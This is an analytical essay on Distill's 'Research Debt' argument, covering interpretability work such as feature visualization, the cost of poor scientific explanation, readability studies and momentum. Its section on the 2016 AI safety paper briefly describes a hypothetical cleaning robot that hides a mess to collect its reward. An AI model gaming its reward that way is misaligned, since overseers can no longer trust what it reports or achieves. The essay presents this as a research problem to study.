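# Distill's research-debt argument and AI safety

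## What Distill was, and three meanings of understanding a neural network

Distill was a peer-reviewed journal of machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It was published only on the web, and many of its articles had interactive diagrams. Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research teams, launched it on 20 March 2017 with backing from Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and others. The volunteers who ran it put it on hiatus on 2 July 2021, and it has not resumed publication.

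Olah and Carter argued that researchers explain their work badly, which makes it harder for everyone who comes later to understand. Their argument was about science in general, but Olah had also co-written a well-known paper on AI safety, the research meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm, nine months before Distill's launch. He later built a career on working out what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI. Whether Distill should be interpreted in light of that later career depends partly on what "understanding a neural network" means, because people use the phrase in at least three senses.

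### The founders and the dates

Olah, a Canadian then in his mid-twenties, had no university degree. He left the University of Toronto after a year of mathematics, and in 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to go straight into research or business. He joined Google Brain as an intern in 2015 and was a research scientist there by the time Distill launched. He was known largely for a blog that explained neural networks with unusually careful drawings. By his own account, readers had opened its articles more than two million times by March 2017, and some university courses assigned them. Most had taken him 50 to 200 hours to write. He announced that he would stop writing about neural networks on the blog and put the effort into Distill.

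On the Data Stories podcast episode *NYT Graphics and D3 with Mike Bostock and Shan Carter*, Shan Carter described studying economics, learning journalism on the job and joining the New York Times in about 2006. Carter was a graphics editor there, working from San Francisco, mainly on interactive graphics for the paper's website. In 2017 Carter's title at Google Brain was software engineer.

Distill's two founders published its first article, Olah and Carter (2016), *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, on 8 September 2016, before the journal's formal launch on 20 March 2017. Three more articles followed in 2016, according to the list in ML Anthology's *Distill 2016*, and Olah contributed to two of them. Two days after the launch, the founders published the essay that gave the project its slogan, Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), about the accumulation of ideas that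 researchers publish but never properly explain. The closing notice, *Distill Hiatus* (2021), announced a one-year break that could be extended indefinitely, and gave burnout and doubts about the journal format as reasons. Articles already under review could still be published, which is presumably why the list of issues in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* continues to September 2021.

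Distill's first article, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, is a fair example of what the journal offered readers. It explains four ways of extending recurrent neural networks, which process sequences such as text or speech one step at a time. One extension, the Neural Turing Machine, gives the network a bank of memory slots. Training adjusts numbers a little at a time, but a choice such as "read slot five" can't be adjusted gradually, so the network reads every slot at once, each to a different degree. If the slots hold the values M₁, M₂ and so on, and the network assigns them weights a₁, a₂ and so on that add up to one, it reads the sum a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + …, and training can shift those weights smoothly. The article shows this in a series of diagrams. For another of the four methods, Olah and Carter print the complete diagram, admit that it is a bit complicated, and then rebuild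 it piece by piece. The methods came from other people's papers, and Olah and Carter added the explanation, with a public copy on GitHub where readers could suggest corrections.

Some articles went further. One let readers feed their own examples to a network that produces handwriting and watch its internal values change. Michael Nielsen, a research fellow at Y Combinator Research and a member of the journal's steering committee, described an ideal article in his launch-day post, *Distill* (Nielsen, 2017). Its readers would be able to alter a model, test a hypothesis and immediately see the result. He called this an aspiration and described the articles available that day as "expository".

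### What training leaves unexplained

No one knows how to write a program by hand that sorts photographs into categories such as "dog" and "spoon", because no one can list the rules that tell a dog from everything else by the brightness of pixels. Engineers instead build a neural network, which has many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The pixels go in at the bottom and a score for each category comes out at the top.

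At first the weights are random and so are the answers. Training consists of showing the network a photograph whose category is known, measuring how wrong the scores are, and changing every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. If L is the error and w one of the weights, the change is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After a very large number of such steps the network classifies photographs well, including ones it has never met.

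The engineers understand every part of this procedure, and it gives them millions of weights that work, but they don't know why the weights work. Nobody had to decide that fur or ears matter, and no neuron is labeled with what it responds to. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared this to finding a program on the internet, with no author or documentation, that could do things no programmer knew how to do. People would rush to take it apart. The comparison is a good one, although the people who want to take a neural network apart are also the people who made it.

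### Three jobs for one classifier

One way to help others "understand" this classifier is to explain how training works. This is exposition, which means explaining ideas, methods or results to people. Good exposition would use the formula above to show, perhaps with a slider for η, why steps that are too large overshoot and steps that are too small make training slow. It succeeds when the reader grasps the method. The same explanation applies to every network trained this way, so the writer doesn't need to examine a particular one, and a reader could understand the method fully without knowing what the dog classifier responds to in a picture.

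Finding that out is interpretability, which means finding what a particular trained model has learned and how it produces its outputs. Distill published a much-developed example eight months after the launch, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017). Its subject is GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. The method turns training around. The weights now stay fixed and the picture changes. One starts from random noise, picks a neuron, and alters the pixels step by step so that the neuron responds more strongly. If a is the neuron's response and x the picture, the basic step is

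x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Naively optimising an image to excite a neuron produces a mess of fine patterns that resembles nothing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got recognisable pictures partly by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that still excited the neuron after these changes could build up.

One neuron in the middle of GoogLeNet seems to respond to fur. The first picture generated to excite it looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes, which suggested that it detected dog heads. The three researchers then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the calculation that favoured pictures unlike one another. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and in one the curves ran the other way, but all of them showed fur. Real photographs that excited the neuron were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and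 texture resembled a dog's coat.

Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and from cases like it the researchers inferred that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. They acknowledged that their technique alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. Still, they had learned something about GoogLeNet that no description of the training method contains. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short summary for a wider public, describes how early layers detect edges and later layers build these up into textures, patterns and parts of objects.

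Neither job settles whether the classifier is safe to use. A hospital that uses one to read medical scans needs to know how often it will be wrong on the hospital's own patients, and whether someone will notice when it is. These questions belong to AI safety, which ranges from accidents in present systems to the loss of control over advanced ones. These concerns come almost directly from the paper Olah had helped write the year before.

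### AI safety in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) was an attempt to ground AI safety in ordinary machine learning research. Dario Amodei and Olah, both then at Google Brain, were joint first authors, and their four co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Until then, much of the public discussion of AI accidents had been about superintelligent machines, and research institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had taken a rather philosophical approach. Engineers working on the safety of physical systems had mathematically verified the rules of an aircraft collision avoidance system, but such proofs were often not feasible for modern machine learning. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and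 described the paper's five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It illustrates its five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects), or collect its reward by covering up a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). Its owner has time to check only a little of its work, so it must learn from scarce feedback what to throw out and what to keep (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping, but without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). Behaviour it learned in a factory, for example, may do damage in an office (distributional shift).

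The last of these is the hospital's problem. Amodei and colleagues warn of a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no human looks at the case. They call the training distribution of cases p₀ and the distribution in use p\*. They want the system to often do well on p\* and to detect when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

One approach they review does not require anyone to know what a single neuron detects. It assumes that a given scan x has the same probability of diagnosis y in both places, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x), and only the mix of scans differs. One can then weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that scans common at the new hospital count for more, and estimate the error rate there without any new diagnoses. The method has two serious weaknesses. The estimate becomes useless if the two mixes are very different, because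 a few examples then carry enormous weights. Worse for safety, no one can test the assumption, and if it is false the method may fail without any sign.

Interpretability might still help. If a researcher found that a scan classifier relied on a neuron that responds to some irrelevant mark on the film, the hospital would have a good reason to distrust the classifier before any patient was harmed. The furry spoon is a harmless example of the same sort. But someone would still have to work out how the features the neurons detect affect the classifier's error rate.

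"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not include interpretability among its five problems. Near the end, it lists "transparency", the question of how to understand what complicated systems are doing, with related topics such as privacy, fairness and policy. Olah and his co-authors thought these topics urgent and expected them to overlap with accidents. So in June 2016 Olah had publicly presented interpretability as related to the problem of accidents, but not yet as a way to solve it. The first Distill article came out less than three months later. Its acknowledgments list Amodei and Dan Mané, another of the paper's co-authors, among those who gave feedback, which shows little more than that the two projects shared a circle of colleagues.

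### The question about Distill

The founders' statements from the week of the launch are mostly about exposition. The Google announcement (Carter and Olah, 2017, in *Distill*) presents the journal as a support for "human understanding of machine learning". Neither the announcement nor *Research Debt* mentions safety. On the journal's about page, however, Distill's editors call for making machine learning techniques transparent "so we can understand and safely control how they work". That page also mentions the indefinite hiatus, so someone edited it after July 2021, and its current wording alone doesn't show what the founders had in mind in 2017. In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that understanding what goes on inside AI systems seemed to him one of the biggest tools for finding out how they might fail, but he was talking about interpretability research, not the purpose of a journal.

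An article can serve more than one of these aims. *Feature Visualization*, for example, teaches a method and reports the results of applying it to GoogLeNet. A journal can also serve several aims, and Distill's founders, backers and readers may have wanted different things from it. Which of the three aims did each group want Distill to serve?

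## The cost argument: explaining once or being misunderstood many times

The founders' own argument for better explanations is that learning a subject takes too long. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter compare learning a subject such as mathematics to climbing a mountain. A newcomer spends years climbing over what others have piled up, then adds a stone to the top, which makes the climb a little longer for the next person. People who have made the climb tend to be proud of it. Olah and Carter think it could be far easier, because good tutorials, reviews and textbooks work like staircases and researchers have built too few of them.

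Olah and Carter take the word "debt" from programmers. A team in a hurry to release a feature may write messy code, with bad variable names and no documentation. The feature works, but everyone who has to change the code later loses time, and programmers call this technical debt. Researchers do something similar when they publish a result in whatever form will do and go on to the next one. Olah and Carter define research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor", where interpretive labor is the effort it takes for one person to understand another's idea. They accept that every new idea starts out rough, but object to leaving it that way.

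Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt. The first is poor exposition, where nobody has explained an important idea well, so each reader has to struggle through the original. The second is undigested ideas, which are still rough because no one has found the right analogy or way of thinking about them. The third is bad abstractions and notation, which are early choices that everyone is now stuck with. For example, physicists chose which electric charge to call positive long before anyone discovered the electron, so an object with extra electrons is negative. Olah and Carter also agree with those who think π is the wrong constant. It is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, but most formulas use the radius, so a quarter turn is π/2. The fourth is noise. Researchers publish far too many papers for anyone to sort through, and it is hard to find the one sentence in a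 typical paper that would tell a reader whether to read it. Olah and Carter think experts feel research debt mainly as noise.

A good tutorial helps with poor exposition straight away. Bad notation is harder to fix, and living with this kind of research debt is sometimes less work than removing it. Swapping the names of positive and negative charge would spare future students a small confusion, but every working physicist would have to relearn the signs, and every old textbook would be wrong.

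### Interpretive labor

The phrase "interpretive labor" comes from anthropology, where it originally had to do with violence. In *Dead zones of the imagination*, a revised version of a 2006 lecture, Graeber (2012) used it for the constant work of imagining other people's points of view. He argued that people who can rely on force don't need to do this work, so it falls on those beneath them. During his fieldwork in Madagascar, an official who had often talked with him in Malagasy once told him in French that the office was closed. Graeber pretended not to understand, but the official just kept repeating the French. Graeber guessed, and others confirmed, that in Malagasy the official would have had to explain why everyone was going home early.

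Elizabeth Van Nostrand borrowed the term for *Interpretive Labor* (2015), a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass, and applied it both to people trying to understand and to people trying to be understood. Straining to follow an accent is interpretive labor, and so is changing how one speaks to help the listener. Some of Van Nostrand's examples are close to research, such as newcomers having to absorb a field's jargon unless experts slow down and explain it, and programmers writing comments in their code. Van Nostrand thought that, with a few exceptions, people of lower status do this work for people of higher status.

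Olah and Carter cite both writers, and Van Nostrand commented on their essay before it came out. They kept the idea that either side can supply the effort but dropped the part about status, which would have been useful to them. Students will work to understand a famous researcher who writes badly, while an unknown researcher who writes just as badly goes unread.

In 2018, Van Nostrand added a correction to the post, which had mixed up problems that understanding solves completely, such as the accent, with problems that remain even when both sides understand each other perfectly. The correction applies to research too, because a clear explanation won't fix a paper that is wrong or useless.

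### The arithmetic

An author writes an explanation once, but every reader has to work to understand it. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so a change that saves each of them one second saves about 28 hours, which Olah and Carter round up to 30. Four years later, in a second 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), Olah said readers had opened his most popular tutorial, on a kind of recurrent network called an LSTM, several million times. Saving a million readers one second each would save 278 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work.

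In research, the readers are also authors. Suppose that N researchers all want to understand each other's work, and that each spends a hours explaining their own and b hours understanding each colleague's. Every one of them then spends

a + b(N − 1)

hours. Olah and Carter write this as O(a + bN), a notation that keeps only the rate of growth. The first term stays the same however large the group becomes, and the second grows with every new member.

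Olah and Carter give no figures for a and b, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the model. In this example, a quick write-up takes its author 10 hours and each reader 4, while a careful one takes its author 40 hours and each reader 2. The table gives the hours each researcher spends.

| Researchers in the group | Everyone writes quickly | Everyone writes carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 48 |
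| 16 | 70 | 70 |
| 48 | 198 | 134 |
| 81 | 330 | 200 |

In a group of five, careful writing takes more time than it saves. Quick and careful writing take the same total time in a group of 16, and careful writing takes less in larger groups. If each person can spare at most 200 hours, quick writers can keep up with each other in a group of up to 48, and careful writers in a group of up to 81. Olah and Carter argue that when a group outgrows its limit, its members protect themselves by specialising, and the field splits into parts that no longer follow each other's work.

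In the 2021 interview, Olah put the same model in terms of totals. The group spends aN hours on explaining, which grows in proportion to N, and bN(N − 1) hours on understanding, which grows with the square of N. For the 48 quick writers, that makes 480 hours of explaining and 9,024 of understanding, which suggests that they spend too little time explaining.

An author who switches from quick to careful writing spends 30 more hours and saves each colleague two, and gets time back only if the colleagues switch as well. This is one reason Olah and Carter wanted a journal that would reward careful explanation.

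Olah added in 2021 that the value of an explanation is "non-linear". Most improvements bring smaller and smaller returns, but an explanation that becomes better than every existing one may go from a thousand readers to a million, because everyone now turns to it first. This is right about readers, but the value need not jump with their number. If the best existing tutorial takes an hour to work through, a new one that takes 61 minutes attracts nobody, while one that takes 59 attracts everybody but saves each of them only a minute. The gain can be much larger if, as the interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested, a clear explanation also brings in people who would never have attempted the subject. In either case a second-best tutorial is worth very little, so people who want to explain things would do better to look for ideas that nobody has explained well than to write another introduction where decent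 ones exist.

### Does anyone need to follow everyone?

The model's weakest assumption is that all N researchers want to follow all the others. Olah stated it as a condition in 2021 ("if you want everybody to understand all the work"), and no one in a field of thousands meets it. If each person instead follows k colleagues, and k stays the same as the field grows, the time each person needs is a + bk, and the field can grow forever without anyone running out of time.

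In the example, careful writing still saves more effort than it takes whenever an average piece of work has more than 15 readers, whatever the size of the field. So there is still a case for explaining well, at least for work that people will read, but it doesn't follow that badly explained fields must fragment.

Specialisation isn't always a loss. A surgeon who doesn't read dermatology papers has more time for surgery. Lucy Keer, who left physics after a thesis, liked the essay very much. In drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled*, Keer recalls the historian E. T. Bell's description of Henri Poincaré as the last universalist, and accepts that the days when one person could range over all of mathematics are probably gone for good. Keer argues more modestly that it would be very easy to improve on present explanations once people put resources into it. I think that is easier to defend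 than a case for explanation that depends on holding whole fields together.

Specialisation has drawbacks. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* describes scientific "silos", communities between which knowledge travels slowly, so facts that would be useful together may stay in separate literatures for years. Better explanations might help someone who reads papers in a neighbouring field, but not someone who never learns that a relevant paper exists.

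### How much of the difficulty can a writer remove?

The model also assumes that the more time an author spends explaining, the less time readers need to understand. Olah later gave a reason to doubt this. He had noticed that experts often work hard on an explanation, hear that it is difficult to follow, and make it worse by adding detail. His theory was that authors know the terms by heart and already care about the result, while readers have to hold everything in a working memory of about seven items and don't yet know why they should care. His remedies include diagrams, notes on equations and fewer new terms. These take skill as well as time, so an author without the skill could spend the extra 30 hours without saving readers any time.

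Some of the difficulty lies in the subject, and no writer can remove it. Suppose a reader spends four hours on a quick write-up, three of them on ideas that really are hard. The best possible explanation would cut the reader's time to three hours, rather than the two assumed earlier. If that explanation takes the author 40 hours, it saves the group time only if there are more than 31 members. The largest group that can keep up on 200 hours each rises from 48 to only 54, compared with 81 under the earlier figures. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of a reader's effort is avoidable, which Olah and Carter don't estimate.

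### Is it a debt?

Research debt differs from a loan, where the lender agrees to the terms. A researcher who saves 30 hours by leaving a paper unclear takes time from readers who never agreed to it. This is closer to what economists call an externality, like smoke from a factory. The lack of clarity also does almost no harm if nobody reads the paper or a better method replaces it within a year.

But no one knows in advance which papers these will be. Olah and Carter explained attention and the Neural Turing Machine with equal care in Distill's first article. Attention became the basis of nearly all modern language models, while the Neural Turing Machine largely fell out of use.

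Keer points out that technical debt tends to compound. Research debt doesn't compound in a + b(N − 1), where each colleague's work is a separate item, but it can when results build on earlier ones. If a student must understand ten earlier results before starting on an eleventh, at four hours each, every student needs 40 hours of preparation. Halving the time for each result saves every future student 20 hours. This version of the argument doesn't assume that all researchers follow each other's work, because students have to understand the earlier results in any case.

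As his worst case in the 2021 interview, Olah recalled an article in which the mathematician William Thurston described, as Olah understood it, killing a field by proving the accessible results without explaining them. Other people couldn't build on work they didn't understand, and they would get no credit for proving the same results again.

### Evidence on the burden of learning

Economists have a related idea called the burden of knowledge, associated with Benjamin Jones. As knowledge accumulates, people have to train longer or specialize more narrowly before they can add to it. In an interview with Olah, Wiblin suggested that in many fields people can't contribute until they are 30, and in some until 35 or 40, though this was his impression and not a measurement.

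*Pandora's Box* (2023), a column in a psychiatry journal, summarises a study of 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The researchers used the CD index, which is high when later authors cite a work without also citing the earlier work it built on. They found that output had grown enormously but innovation had not kept pace, and considered the burden of knowledge as one explanation.

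The burden of knowledge isn't the only possible explanation for science's slowdown. *against the burden of knowledge* compares science to a car that burns more and more fuel while its acceleration falls. The car may be going uphill, but the road may also be rough, or the engine worn out. Even if the burden of knowledge is the right explanation, it isn't the same as research debt, because a perfectly explained body of knowledge would still take longer to learn as it grew. Citation counts can't show how many hours students lose to bad explanations and how many they would have needed anyway.

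### Evidence on readability

Studies of scientific prose come closer to the quality of explanation. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, analysed 709,577 abstracts from 123 journals, published between 1881 and 2015. The journals covered the biomedical and life sciences and science in general. One of their two measures was the Flesch Reading Ease score:

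206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A score of 100 is meant to suit a child of ten or eleven, and a score between 0 and 30 is meant to suit a college graduate. The share of abstracts scoring below 0 rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015. Only two of the 123 journals clearly became easier to read by this measure. In six other journals, the researchers compared abstracts with full articles and found that harder abstracts tended to belong to harder articles, with a correlation of 0.60.

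Scientific writing may have become harder to read because science became more complicated, and Plavén-Sigray and colleagues couldn't test this directly. But they did find a growing use of general scientific jargon, words such as "furthermore" and "novel" that belong to no particular subject. More complicated science doesn't require these words, so at least part of the decline looks avoidable, as Olah and Carter's argument needs it to be. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which academics understood abstracts better when they were rewritten to be more readable.

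Still, a Flesch score is a poor measure of whether a reader will understand an idea. "The functor is exact" scores about 76, which is supposed to be easy, but it means nothing to anyone who hasn't studied the relevant algebra. The formula also doesn't account for diagrams, which Distill put much of its effort into.

Other studies have mixed results. *Evaluation by Citation* compares abstracts from 1960–1974 with abstracts from 1990–2004 and finds the later ones harder to read in eight of nine sets, although the differences were modest and articles in the *Lancet* became easier. *Readability of the 100 Most-Cited Neuroimaging Papers Assessed by Common Readability Formulae* finds no significant difference by year of publication. Its sample is small and limited to unusually successful papers, but the reviews in it were harder to read than the experimental papers, which is awkward for anyone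 who hopes that reviews will clear research debt.

The most recent figures, from *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*, show that abstracts were becoming very slightly easier to read until October 2023. Readability then fell by about 0.3 points a month for authors in countries where English isn't the native language and 0.1 points for the rest. The subject can't have become more complicated that autumn, so the change must have been in how people wrote. AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause, since they were spreading at the time and non-native speakers had the most reason to use them, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

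### Evidence on large fields

*Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, by an immunologist with more than fifty years in the subject, discusses Chu and Evans's study of 90 million papers. They found that as a field receives more research, its new papers have less influence, as measured by citations. Accepted ideas become harder to challenge, and the field ossifies.

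This fits what Olah and Carter say about noise, because people who can't read everything will probably fall back on the papers they already know. It fits their prediction of fragmentation less well, because a field whose members all keep citing the same classics is stuck but hasn't broken up. Bad explanation is also only one possible reason researchers overlook good work. *Delayed Recognition*, which is about papers that went unnoticed for years before others began to cite them, lists eight proposed causes, including authors' modest communication skills, information overload, conflict with existing theory and the author's place in the social hierarchy of science.

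The immunologist also mentions that the number of papers published in most disciplines has grown about 16-fold in fifty years, which means it has doubled every twelve or thirteen years. In Olah and Carter's model, halving the time needed to understand a paper roughly doubles the number of papers a person can follow. If a field achieved this for everything it published, then after about twelve years of growth at that rate, a person could follow only the same share of its papers as before.

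## The thinking argument: whether explaining an idea improves it

Olah and Carter's case in *Research Debt* is half about saving readers' time and half about undigested ideas. Sometimes a few people have thought such an idea through but never published their better version. Olah and Carter think of notation, abstractions and diagrams as user interfaces for ideas. Good ones should help experts think, as well as help beginners learn.

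Schoolchildren, for example, learn to work out 47 × 28 more easily than XLVII × XXVIII. Arabic numerals also help people who can already calculate, because they break the problem into four small multiplications that anyone can do on paper.

Olah and Carter infer that explaining is a form of research. They argue that a good explanation often changes the idea, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. So researchers can't leave explaining to less skilled non-experts, or to a single textbook author, who would have too little time for each idea. Olah and Carter call refining an idea and explaining it well "research distillation", a term unrelated to the engineering technique of training a small AI model on a large one's outputs.

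Whether this follows depends on what explaining does for the expert. Explaining an idea may only show experts which parts of it they hadn't understood, which helps them but adds little to the field. Or it may produce a way of thinking that leads other people to new results, in which case it's hard to see why it shouldn't count as research. Olah and Carter don't separate these two benefits, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

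### Thurston's two fields

The essay's reference list includes several works on tools for thought, such as Michael Nielsen's "Thought as a Technology" and a 1968 paper by Douglas Engelbart and William English on using computers to augment human intellect. Of these, William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics*, written in 1993, bears most directly on the argument.

Thurston thought that mathematicians' real product is human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken's proof relied on a massive computer calculation and caused controversy. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the result.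 He compared them to someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realises that the list isn't what they wanted.

People can picture even a basic concept in many ways. Thurston lists seven ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, and what a curve looks like under stronger and stronger microscopes. He remembered working hard to reconcile them, and thought the differences tend to disappear when people write formal definitions.

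Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. He had written his proofs in foliations, an area of geometry, in a conventional, formidable style, and people told him he was killing the field. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces called 3-manifolds, he concentrated on explaining his way of thinking. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish proofs. This time the field thrived, and other mathematicians found their own proofs of his main theorem. Their work helped develop concepts that Thurston thought interesting in themselves.

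So explanation apparently led to new mathematics. But Thurston had also started leaving more theorems for others to prove and take credit for. He believed both changes mattered, and comparing two fields can't separate their effects.

Thurston also had his own work to defend. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget his essay was a reply to Jaffe and Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used him as an example. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but thought it steered the discussion away from the need for reliable proofs in the written record.

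Thurston was more cautious about notation than Olah and Carter. He was sure that names such as "group" and "manifold", which replaced long technical descriptions, made insights easier to communicate, but he left open whether they gave experts any new insight.

### What Goh learned from a diagram

Distill published its own example, Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), which explains momentum, a small change to the training procedure that can make training much faster.

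Training a neural network means moving its weights downhill on a landscape whose height is the error. If the landscape has a long, narrow valley, large steps bounce from wall to wall and small ones take forever to get along the floor. Momentum gives the procedure a short memory. At each step it adds the current slope to a fading total of earlier slopes, and moves the weights according to that total:

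z ← βz + ∂L/∂w

w ← w − αz

Here α is the step size, like η in the earlier formula, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old total carries over. When β is 0, this is ordinary training. People usually compare momentum to a heavy ball rolling downhill, which smooths out the bouncing and picks up speed. Goh accepts this comparison but thinks it leaves too much unexplained, such as why momentum creates oscillations of its own.

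Goh studies the simplest landscape that has the problem, a smooth bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The bowl has a set of directions in which the errors don't affect each other. Each of these has a number λ, its eigenvalue, which measures how sharply the bowl curves that way. One step of ordinary training multiplies the error in that direction by

1 − αλ

An interactive diagram splits the error into three parts, with eigenvalues of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the reader drags a slider to change the step size α. At α = 1, the error in the steepest direction disappears in one step, but the error in the next direction shrinks by only 10% a step and in the shallowest by 1%. This is why training often starts well and then seems to stall. A larger α speeds up progress in the shallow directions, but above 2 the error in the steepest direction grows with every step. The best compromise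 is an α of about 1.98, where the slowest errors shrink by 2% a step.

Another version of the diagram adds a slider for β. At the best settings for this bowl (α ≈ 3.3 and β ≈ 0.67), the errors in all three directions end up shrinking at the same rate, about 18% a step. One step with momentum eventually reduces the error as much as ten steps without it. In the long run, each step multiplies the error by the same factor, √β, over a wide range of eigenvalues.

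Distill's editors (2018) presumably meant this when they wrote, in an update on the journal's first year, that momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways". They say Goh discovered this effect by turning a mental picture into a working diagram, which exposed gaps in the picture.

The episode is a good example of an explanation teaching its author something. It's less convincing as an example of research, because Goh's analysis follows earlier papers, and an expert could have seen from the formulas, without a diagram, that the rates were equal. The story also comes from the journal's editors, who had reason to be proud of the article because Olah had edited it and Carter had redesigned many of its diagrams.

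### Clear explanations that are wrong

An explanation can be clear and still contain mistakes. A reviewer found two non-trivial errors in the draft of Goh's article, and a reader later found an equation that was off by one. A footnote also gives the long-run factor as 2√β, which is twice the correct value. With that factor, the method's errors would grow whenever β is above ¼, although the article recommends values close to 1. If a diagram had used that formula, someone would have noticed the mistake at once. This is a point in favour of diagrams that calculate, though they can't reveal mistakes in formulas they don't use.

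Beginners are poor at noticing errors. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) randomly assigned 149 trainee primary teachers to one of two short videos about force, designed to be equally easy to follow. One taught correctly that a force makes an object accelerate. The other taught the common misconception that a moving object has force stored in it and stops when the force runs out. On a scale from 0 to 1, misconceptions rose from 0.34 to 0.65 among those who watched the wrong video, but only from 0.33 to 0.35 among those who watched the correct one. Yet the two groups were about equally confident that they had understood, averaging 1.66 and 1.71 on a five-point scale where 1 is the most confident.

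Even experts can fool themselves. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) recall that Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was the most likely. But the explanation he then gave in words would have led to wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

### Do interactive articles teach more?

Distill put a lot of work into interactive diagrams, on the assumption that they convey things that text can't. *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020), a review published in Distill, identifies five strengths of the format, including playfulness and a lighter mental load, but acknowledges that there has been little testing of whether such articles help people learn. Many readers may never use the interactive parts. Some Distill articles linked to notebooks in which readers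 could rerun and change the experiments, and the editors reported in 2018 that about 3% of those articles' readers had opened one.

*exploRNN* (2020) reports an experiment close to Distill's own subject. It describes an interactive website about recurrent networks, including the LSTM, the subject of Olah's most popular tutorial. The researchers randomly assigned 37 students to either the website or an illustrated text with the same information, then tested them.

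| Average result | Text | Interactive website |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 63% |
| Comprehension | 65% | 66% |
| Applying the ideas to new cases | 58% | 68% |
| How much students liked it, out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The researchers had expected the website to do better than the text on all three tests. They reported a significant difference only in recall, where the text did better. Even that result is doubtful. They put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.028, but the usual two-sided test gives 0.056, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The firmest finding is that students liked the website more. The experiment gives no good evidence of a real benefit, though with so few students it could easily have missed one.

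*Do Interactive Simulations in Journal Articles Promote Learning?* reports that undergraduates who read a psychology article with interactive simulations of the experimental tasks did better on a test afterwards than those who had images or videos instead. It probably helped that they could try the tasks the article described. Other animations need a narrator to explain them. Hans Rosling's TED talk made an animated chart of the world's health and wealth famous, but according to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, viewers without his narration understood the animation less well than a static graph.

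Pictures can also make people overconfident. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a study in which people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could do it themselves, even though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

Writing an explanation can show people that they understand less than they thought. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, the participants rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts or film plots, and later studies found the same illusion in experts.

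This is the best experimental support for Olah and Carter's claim that explaining helps people think, but it supports only the modest version of that claim. Participants noticed gaps in their knowledge by writing, but they still had to fill those gaps themselves. Watching a clear video didn't reveal such gaps to Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's students.

### Using ideas before anyone can explain them

Research can also make a lot of progress with ideas that nobody has digested. Two of the works Goh cites for the picture of momentum as a heavy ball date from 1959 and 1964. In 2020, three years after Goh's article, Meta AI's *A deeper understanding of the role of momentum in non convex optimization* still described the method as poorly understood in theory. According to the best theory of its speed, training was slower with momentum than without it, contrary to everyday experience. Real networks are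 much more complicated than Goh's bowl, but engineers had used momentum on them anyway because it worked.

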